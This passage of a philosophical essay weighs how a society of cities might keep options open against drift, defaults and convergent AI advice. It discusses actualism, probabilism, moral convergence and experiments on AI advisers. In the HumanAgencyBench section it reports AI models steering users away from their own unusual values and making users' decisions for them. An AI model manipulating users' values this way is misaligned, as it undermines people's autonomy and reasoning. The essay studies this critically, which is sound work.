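The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), which traces the original case to Holly Smith in 1978, sets out serious objections to both views. Possibilism can require people to take a step that they know will end in disaster. For example, it seems to require Procrastinate to accept even if the lack of a review would drive the friend to suicide. Actualism lets people escape their duties by being bad. If a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, actualists seem to have to tell him to kill the one, even though he could kill nobody. Baker, who sums up the possibilist position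 as "Ought implies can. No one ever said ought implies is likely to," thinks both sides succeed in showing that the other's view is absurd.

Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they hold both that Procrastinate ought to decline and that he ought to accept and write the review. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they explain how he could still do everything he ought. He should decline only because he would not write the review if he accepted, so if he did accept and write it, he would no longer have that reason to decline. In another passage, quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they distinguish how to evaluate an option from which options to compare. The cities should look at what their successors would do with the college when comparing keeping it with closing it. But if they also consider keeping it and then weighing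 the evidence for apprenticeship fairly, that plan may be the best, even if they are unlikely to carry it out.

Much of the dispute disappears when somebody else will make the later choice. Baker takes it as uncontroversial that other people's dispositions are part of a person's situation. Philosophers are puzzled about whether Procrastinate may treat his own laziness the same way. Possibilists can also agree that a friend who knows Procrastinate should advise him to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman compares this to dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

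The present generation is more like the friend than like Procrastinate, since other people will make most future decisions. On both views, the present generation should value an option by how those people would use it. Possibilism would support a higher value only if humanity counted as one agent planning its whole life, and the forum commenter seems right to doubt that it does.

### Weighing the chances

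Procrastinate is certain to fail, but nobody can be that sure what people who aren't born yet will do. Yishai Cohen and Travis Timmerman propose a middle view in *Probabilism*, which gives each later free choice a weight equal to its probability. In their main example, Stella, a doctor, can give a patient two injections. Both together cure him, the first alone harms him, and without either he stays ill. She may fail to give the second.

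Suppose the cure is worth 100, staying ill is worth 0 and the first injection alone is worth −20. If there is a 30% chance that Stella will give the second injection, starting the treatment is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20, or 16, so she should start. If the first injection alone would kill the patient and is therefore worth −1,000, starting is worth −670, so she should not. A possibilist would tell her to start in both cases because she could finish. An actualist who thought she would not finish would tell her not to start in either case. Probabilism seems more sensible than both because it considers how much is at stake.

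Cohen and Timmerman tie this to a controversial claim about free will. They argue that a free choice can't be a settled fact before the person makes it, so there is no truth yet about what Stella would freely do, only a probability. People who reject that claim can still use the arithmetic, because a forecaster's uncertainty can supply the probabilities. The formula for the apprentice schools, 30a − 70b, also uses a forecaster's uncertainty in this way.

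Timmerman and Cohen have also defended hybridism, a view that uses "ought" in two senses. The first guides what to do now, taking people's predictable failings into account. The second requires people to do the best they could, and they may deserve blame for falling short. On this view, the cities could be right to close a college that their successors would ignore, and the successors could still be at fault for being people who would ignore it.

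The objection that actualism lets people off too easily also applies to the present generation, because what people do now helps to determine what later people would do. Suppose the councils choose an adviser that never mentions apprenticeship, and thirty years later they close the college because young voters have no interest in it. The councils are right about that lack of interest, but their choice of adviser helped to cause it.

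In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Apathetic Andy can spend tonight playing video games or reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues that people should give much more to charity. He will donate his spare income tomorrow only if he reads Singer tonight. A possibilist has to allow the games, since Andy could donate after either evening, but an actualist tells him to read. Similarly, a forecast that nobody will respond to the evidence may be a reason to make people more responsive before considering whether to close the college.

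### Would reflection end in agreement?

If all hundred cities were highly responsive and had the same evidence, most of them might well choose the same school. Supporters of the long reflection hope for something like this on a much larger scale. If every vision of society were as likely to prevail after centuries of debate as before, the debate would have achieved little. But agreement alone doesn't show that people have learned anything.

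In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and also want to act on it. They mean wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor and believes that this is best would not count if she would carry on after learning that something else was better, because what she cares about is helping the poor. Her work may be admirable, but she has no responsiveness on this question. Philosophers say that she wants the good *de re*, and that someone who would change course wants it *de dicto*.

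If such convergence were likely, the number of people who held power would hardly matter. Even a global dictator would probably work out what was valuable and pursue it. Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this. For those readers, the main reason to preserve options would be to ensure that somebody got to reflect.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more doubtful that people's moral views will converge. People today agree on the value of health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, and agreement may end once everyone has plenty of both. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move apart as they do more, just as two walkers who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Some agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890,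 while the American government was trying to stamp out polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Past moral progress is not much more reassuring. Some moral realists think that debate has tended to bring people together, and they take this as a sign that there are moral truths to find. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that values were bound to seem to move towards ours, because we judge them by the values we ended up with. Liberal values may have spread because of who won the major wars, or because they suit industrial economies, and neither cause would necessarily keep improving people's views. Much progress also came from wronged groups that protested, which the roughly 200 million chickens people slaughter each day can't do.

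Superintelligent advisers could help a great deal. Some apparent moral disagreements, such as many about euthanasia, are partly about what would happen if the law changed, and an adviser could settle these. An adviser could also run billions of reflections for each person, from different starting points. But people would still have to care about the results. Politicians generally pick advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to pursue it rather than whether it is mistaken. A person shopping for her partner's birthday may suspect that endless ethical reflection would lead her to spend the money on somebody else, but she will probably buy the present anyway.

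### What is there to learn?

Whether agreement among the cities is good news depends partly on what makes a moral view correct. If moral truth is independent of what anyone thinks, as moral realism holds, good reasoning should tend to lead people to agree, and 93 cities with the same school might have found the best one. But they might also share a mistake, and we can't tell from their agreement which has happened. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that convergence on the truth is more likely if realism is correct, but they expect the truth to strike most people as strange. People might accept it and not act on it, so the cities could all come to believe that apprenticeship was best and keep voting for mixed-age groups. Or, if believing it would force them to care, they might prefer not to find out, as people sometimes avoid hearing how much they should give to charity.

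Suppose instead that what is right for each person is what she would value after ideal reflection. If there is one correct way to reflect, the situation is much the same as for the realist. But if people's own standards determine how they should reflect, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect them to reach the same values. They would differ over which intuitions to trust, how much simplicity matters and how far to depart from their initial views. Even two people who became utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, could disagree about which experiences were the happiest.

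On this view, near-unanimity should make people suspicious. Suppose ideal reflection would lead 30 cities to the most popular school and the rest to the other seven. If 93 cities now have the most popular one, at least 63 have the wrong school for them. An outside observer who asked only whether that school was good would miss this.

But this argument is weaker for schools than for the far future. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that the best futures are a very narrow target, so that small differences in values would make people lose most of what they care about. A choice among eight schools is much coarser. People who would disagree about the best possible experience can agree that children should learn to read, and if one school taught reading far better than the rest, most cities might be right to choose it. Unanimity is therefore more suspicious about ultimate aims than about how to achieve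 shared ones.

The right choice might also be whatever people come to value. The cities then can't be wrong to converge, because once they all prefer mixed-age groups, mixed-age groups are best for them. Their responsiveness would be perfect by definition, whether their preferences came from a century of debate or a month of advertising. Someone who holds this view has little reason to worry about soft lock-in, or to preserve options for the sake of better values.

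Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss a version of this view that depends on a person's present preferences instead. By that standard, later people go wrong whenever they stop wanting what she wants today, so she has a reason to lock in her preferences.

A good future may not require full agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely route is that some people, perhaps far fewer than half, find the right view and bargain with the rest. If most people wanted a pleasant, familiar kind of society and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could take our galaxy and the minority all the others, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade could go badly wrong if people made threats, such as to create suffering unless others met their demands. But the possibility of trade makes a mistaken consensus worse than a mistaken majority, because a consensus leaves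 nobody to bargain for the better view.

### Testing a consensus

The most direct test of whether the cities have learned something is whether different evidence would change their choices. An auditor could give mock councils, with the usual advisers, either favourable or unfavourable results from apprentice schools and compare their votes. If the votes were the same, the cities' agreement would be very weak evidence. There is some reason for optimism, since Conlon and Schwardmann found that people's answers to questions with a right answer became more accurate after they discussed them with a chatbot.

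But a council could pass this test and still be stuck. If it cared only about exam marks, it would switch to any school that raised them and never ask whether marks were what mattered. A council that always obeyed its adviser would also pass as long as the adviser read the results properly, but it would go wrong as soon as the adviser did. A gullible council might pass most easily, so the auditor also has to measure how often councils adopt apprenticeship on poor evidence. The test is also hard to apply to basic moral questions. Most realists think that if cruelty is wrong, it could not have been right, so there is no possible world where it is right and an auditor could check whether people notice. The auditor can vary only the arguments people hear, and people are sometimes right to ignore a clever argument.

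Another test is whether people with different starting points, or different advisers, would reach the same conclusion. If five advisers each picked one of the eight schools independently and at random, they would all agree only about once in four thousand times, so their agreement would need another explanation. The school might be the best one, but advisers that learned from the same text may just share a bias, and so may people from very different cities. Some ideas may be so catchy that people adopt them wherever they start from. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the worst of these to black holes, because people who fell for them could never get out.

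What a failure means depends on the metaethics. For a realist, a result that depends on which adviser a city happened to get is a bad sign, because at least some cities must then be wrong. If each city's own ideal reflection determines what is right for it, different starting points should often lead to different schools. In that case, a better test is to keep a city's starting point the same, change its adviser, and see whether the answer changes.

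One could also tell people how they came to their view and ask whether they still endorse it. This seems a good way to expose manipulation, and Pettit's distinction between manipulation and sincere advice gives it some support. If the voters learned that a textbook company had paid the advisers to recommend mixed-age groups, and most then changed their minds, the earlier consensus would have been a poor guide to what they wanted.

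If they did not change their minds, that would show much less. People judge the process that formed their values by the values it gave them, so they will usually approve of a thorough process. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine digital minds designed to enjoy servitude and never complain. Such minds would presumably approve of their design.

A bad origin doesn't make a view wrong. Germany and Japan adopted democracy after losing a war, and their citizens can know this and still have excellent reasons to support it. The voters need a reason for their view that doesn't depend on how they acquired it. People who have experienced more than one kind of school may be able to supply one, so the seven dissenting cities are useful to the other 93 as well as to themselves. If people who know both an apprentice school and a mixed-age group well tend to prefer the mixed-age group, their preference is better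 evidence than the contentment of people who have known only mixed-age groups. Nobody will be able to collect that evidence once the last dissenting city has joined the majority.

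## What could keep options live?

The cities could try to keep options live in three ways. Changing their advisers would mainly address convergent advice, changing how they vote would mainly address defaults, and supporting schools that few people currently want would mainly address cultural drift. Researchers have run experiments on advisers, but the case for the other two measures rests mostly on argument and history.

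### Asking several advisers

The obvious remedy for convergent advice is to consult more than one adviser. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 260 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person made 50 predictions of a single kind, such as whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. For each prediction, they gave an answer, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and could then change their answer. Each adviser was right 70% of the time, while people on their own were right 64% of the time.

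Three advisers helped more than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, people's accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

The level of agreement among the advisers made a bigger difference. When people's first answer about a defendant conflicted with the majority of five advisers, they switched 67% of the time if the advisers were unanimous, 38% if one dissented and 21% if the advisers split three to two. Unanimity helped when the advisers were right, but it also made their mistakes harder to resist. On the income task, people who had started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers contradicted them and 60% of the time when one of the three agreed with them.

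A single dissenting adviser might therefore help a council keep an unpopular view, but the council may not have one. If each of five independent advisers has a 10% chance of recommending something other than the dominant school, the council hears at least one dissent about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). If the five are copies of one model that always agree, it never hears a lone dissenter. Tsuchiya and Baba used decision trees, which are simple statistical models, and picked ones that often disagreed. Chatbots from rival companies may not disagree often. Their questions also had right answers, so the experiment can't show how a council would handle disagreement about what childhood is for.

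Disagreement among advisers has drawbacks too. It made people less confident, and when five advisers split three to two, the advice no longer made people's answers significantly more accurate. A company could instruct one adviser to always disagree, but councils would probably learn to ignore an adviser that objected to everything.

### Whose values should the advice serve?

Advisers could also fit their advice to each city. Matz and colleagues found that personalisation preserved differences between people but could narrow each person's own choices. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) describes a more ambitious personalised adviser, which would model both the user as she is and the person she hopes to become, then recommend whatever would narrow the gap. If she asked whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host offered her, the answer might depend on whether she hoped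 to become a vegetarian.

People's hopes change, which creates what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold the user to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever she aspires to now. Suppose a city that has always prized mixed-age groups becomes interested in apprenticeships. An anchored adviser would treat the interest as a lapse and try to talk the city out of it. An adviser that chased the horizon would go along with it, even if the adviser's own earlier remarks had caused it.

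Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser points out conflicts between what the user says, hopes for and does. Together they work out whether she has really changed her mind or is just finding her ideals hard to live up to. The adviser accepts a radical change only with a radical justification, such as an experience that has transformed her. This protects people from being talked into new values, but it also puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to change. Voters who have known only one kind of school would have no such experience to point to.

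Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, objects that personalised advisers could stabilise domination by turning injustices into personal problems. In a passage that Lang quotes, Queloz adds that the user and the adviser are not equals in a co-reasoning conversation, because the adviser could always remind the user that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. Lang replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025) that strong evidence should be hard to resist, and that the user would be right to take the same evidence seriously if thirty close friends and relatives presented it.

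This seems right about what she used to value. But anyone who has just changed her mind has a long record of thinking otherwise, so the record can't show that the change is a mistake. And if she discussed all 132 occasions with the same adviser, its influence may explain part of the pattern.

Lang also argues that a properly built adviser would learn only from its user, so outsiders would have hardly any way to steer that user. Lang treats how to make companies build it properly as a separate question, but for Pettit it would be the main one, since a company that could secretly alter the adviser would be a doorkeeper. Queloz wants to put preventing domination first and let the public contest the norms advisers follow. Lang broadly agrees with both proposals.

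### Questions and silences

Koralus (2025) points to another problem with personalisation in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*. If an AI system steers everyone differently, people can't compare their experiences, so it is harder for them to notice and challenge the steering. Koralus wants advisers to behave more like good philosophy tutors. A good tutor makes sure that a student knows the main views and faces the hard questions, but the student may answer them differently from the tutor.

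The aim is a judgement that the person would keep whichever relevant questions came up. In one of Koralus's examples, a man in a hurry orders fish and vegetables from a delivery service, as he would have after long thought. If a large banner announces the most popular dish of the day, he may order that instead for fear of missing out. His options are the same, but he has chosen for a reason he would reject after a little questioning.

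An adviser of this kind would ask questions rather than name a school. It might ask a council what children would do all day under each of the eight options, which children each would serve worst, and what would count as failure. This could counter both drift and convergent advice, because the council would have to think about the neglected options.

Questions can steer people too. Koralus accepts that a tutor's own opinion influences which questions the student hears. Lang doubts that any adviser could be completely open about values, since something has to determine what it asks. Rahman and colleagues told their chatbots not to recommend anything, but people's values still shifted in much the same direction. Koralus proposes decentralisation as a safeguard. People would own their advisers, choose among many in a market, and draw on questions that different communities had developed. Nobody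 has tested whether this would keep choices varied. It would also take time, and Koralus accepts that someone who tries to answer every possible question will end up unable to decide.

An adviser could also decline to advise. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. For one group, the AI adviser always made a recommendation. The other group learned that the adviser would advise selectively, and it gave them no advice on two decisions. The researchers compared the groups on the last two decisions, for which everyone received advice.

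Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3% of answers changed to the recommended option after the AI had sometimes kept silent, compared with 38.2% when it had always advised. Among everyone else, the figure was 68.1% after the AI had sometimes kept silent and 73.4% when it had always advised, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think the silences spared confident people some of the effort of weighing advice against their own judgement.

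This result counts against the hope that abstention will keep choices varied, because the people who had been most inclined to resist advice became more receptive to it. Weighted by the size of the two groups, acceptance was about 64% with or without the abstentions. The experiment did not measure variety, and an adviser can't make people's choices more alike on a question it refuses to discuss. But if the cities' advisers all refused to discuss schools, many councils would probably keep the school they had, and they would also lose good advice.

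### What companies promise and what models do

The companies that build these systems have published rules on influencing users. The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to influence people in ways that bypass their reasoning, and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, but acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match it.

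OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. When OpenAI announced the 2025 version, it said its models should help users make their own best decisions, be objective by default and avoid steering people with an agenda. *Our approach to the Model Spec* cites human autonomy and intellectual freedom as the reason OpenAI has its models follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users instead of pursuing the good of humanity on their own judgement. The summary of the August 2026 update in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to these principles.

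A model could follow the rule against agendas perfectly and still lead the cities to make similar choices, since an adviser with no agenda can honestly give a hundred councils the same answer. Anthropic's wording about diversity addresses this problem more directly, but it doesn't define how much sameness is too much.

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. They used AI to write 500 test messages for each behaviour, and another model marked the answers. Average scores ranged from 24% for clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation.

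In the tests of value manipulation, a simulated user cares strongly about something odd, such as palindromes, and must weigh it against an ordinary benefit, such as money. A model loses points if it steers the user towards the ordinary benefit. Meta's models scored 56% and Anthropic's 25%, the lowest of any developer, although Anthropic's did best across the six behaviours. These results are a bad sign for a city with an unusual idea of childhood. In other tests, users asked a model to make an important decision for them, and the typical answer expressed hesitation but still made a recommendation. Anthropic's models scored 60% on those tests, OpenAI's 26% and xAI's 18%.

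Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank the models. A sensible friend might also question a career choice based on palindromes. Each test was a single message, whereas real users can argue back. The models came out before the January 2026 constitution, so their scores can't show whether it has changed how Claude behaves.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that an analysis of 250,000 conversations found that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude, or about one in fifty of those on elections or voting. People more often asked questions such as where candidates stood on an issue. These figures don't show how the answers affected anyone's vote. A councillor who asks only for facts about the eight schools can still be influenced by which facts the adviser mentions.

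### Voting again

New advisers would do little about defaults, but expiry dates for major laws might do more. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that these laws could expire after, for example, twenty years, or once AI systems have done a certain amount of computing. The second measure might be better if AI systems could do a century's thinking in a year.

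MacAskill's example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later, which came into force four years after that. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He thinks interim agreements are most useful where people don't yet know enough to decide well, as with rights for AI systems or the use of resources in space.

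A law with an expiry date lapses unless it is renewed, so inattention no longer keeps it in force. But good laws can lapse too, including laws that protect minorities, and whoever has the most power when a law is up for renewal can demand concessions.

The hundred cities already vote every decade, and they still converge. A new vote is unlikely to produce a new result unless the advisers, the evidence or the voters' experience has changed. When Intelsat's members negotiated again, they had several years of experience to draw on. The cities could likewise require new evidence or advice before each vote, such as results from a trial school, a report from an adviser they had not used before, or a comparison of the last council's predictions with what happened. That comparison would be easier if institutions recorded the assumptions behind each recommendation, as Ji proposes.

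Requiring every council to vote would remove the default. Koralus discusses a similar rule for pensions, under which employees can't proceed until they choose whether to join. The rule is slightly coercive, the order of the options may still influence people, and nobody has enough attention to make every choice this way. Requiring a choice may also have little effect. In the search-engine experiment by Allcott and colleagues, it seems to have changed far fewer people's choices than trying Bing did.

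### Keeping a few schools open

The closest a city can come to trying another kind of school is to learn from a community that already uses it. Such a community keeps its teachers in practice, produces results that others can study, and includes people who can answer questions from experience. It therefore works against drift in a way a library can't. An AI system trained on old books could describe an apprentice school, but a city that wanted to open one would still need people who knew how to run it. Koralus uses John Stuart Mill's distinction between living truths and dead dogma to make a similar point about science. Researchers keep old knowledge robust by testing it against new discoveries, and a society that only inherited the textbooks would lose that robustness.

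Some of the burden falls on children. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14, because further schooling threatened their way of life. Justice William Douglas objected that the court had not heard what two of the three children in the case wanted. The cities would face the same problem if they kept apprentice schools open partly for other people's benefit. They could make it easy for young people to leave, but a community might then lose too many to continue.

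### Is preserving options a kind of steering?

Many people will object that these measures are themselves attempts to steer people. A subsidy for apprentice schools and a rule that advisers must always speak up for the least popular option are both meant to change what people choose. The people who design such measures have decided that variety is good for everyone else. The measures may also keep bad options alive. For example, schools gave up routine beating for good reasons, and nobody should pay to preserve it.

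Promoting an option can lower the average gain. In the earlier formula for apprenticeship, the average gain is 30a − 70b, where a and b are the chances that the cities adopt it if it is better and if it is worse. If promotion makes the cities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt it in either case, their average gain falls by 4 units (30 × 0.1 − 70 × 0.1 = −4). If they become 10 points more likely to adopt it only when it is better, their average gain rises by 3 units. If they instead become 10 points less likely to adopt it when it is worse, their average gain rises by 7 units.

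The cities could therefore try to keep their councils responsive to evidence without promoting any particular school. They could publish results from every school, let outsiders inspect the advisers, and use mock councils to check that different evidence leads to different votes.

Doing nothing would not be neutral either, because it would leave in place the influence of the companies that design the hundred cities' advisers. Sunstein argues that nudges are inevitable, because people always choose within some arrangement that influences them. Koralus thinks this stretches the word "nudge" too far, like saying that urban planning is inevitable because people live in cities, when many old cities grew without a plan. But the advisers are more like a planned city, because companies design them.

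Protecting responsiveness still involves some steering. The cities can't get evidence about apprentice schools unless some exist, and they can't afford to maintain every conceivable kind of school, so whoever allocates the money will favour some options over others. The choice of evidence also steers decisions, since a mock council that sees only exam results will tend to favour schools that are good at exams. Regular reconsideration also suits some ways of life better than others. A community that regards its schooling as a sacred duty may lose part of what it values if it has to justify that duty every ten years, much as a marriage would change if the couple had to renew it every year.

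The cities could limit this steering by holding a lottery among proposed schools that met basic standards of child welfare, and funding the winners long enough for one group of children to finish. A lottery would stop officials from picking their favourites, but the majority would probably still write the welfare standards, and some of the neglected ways might not meet them.
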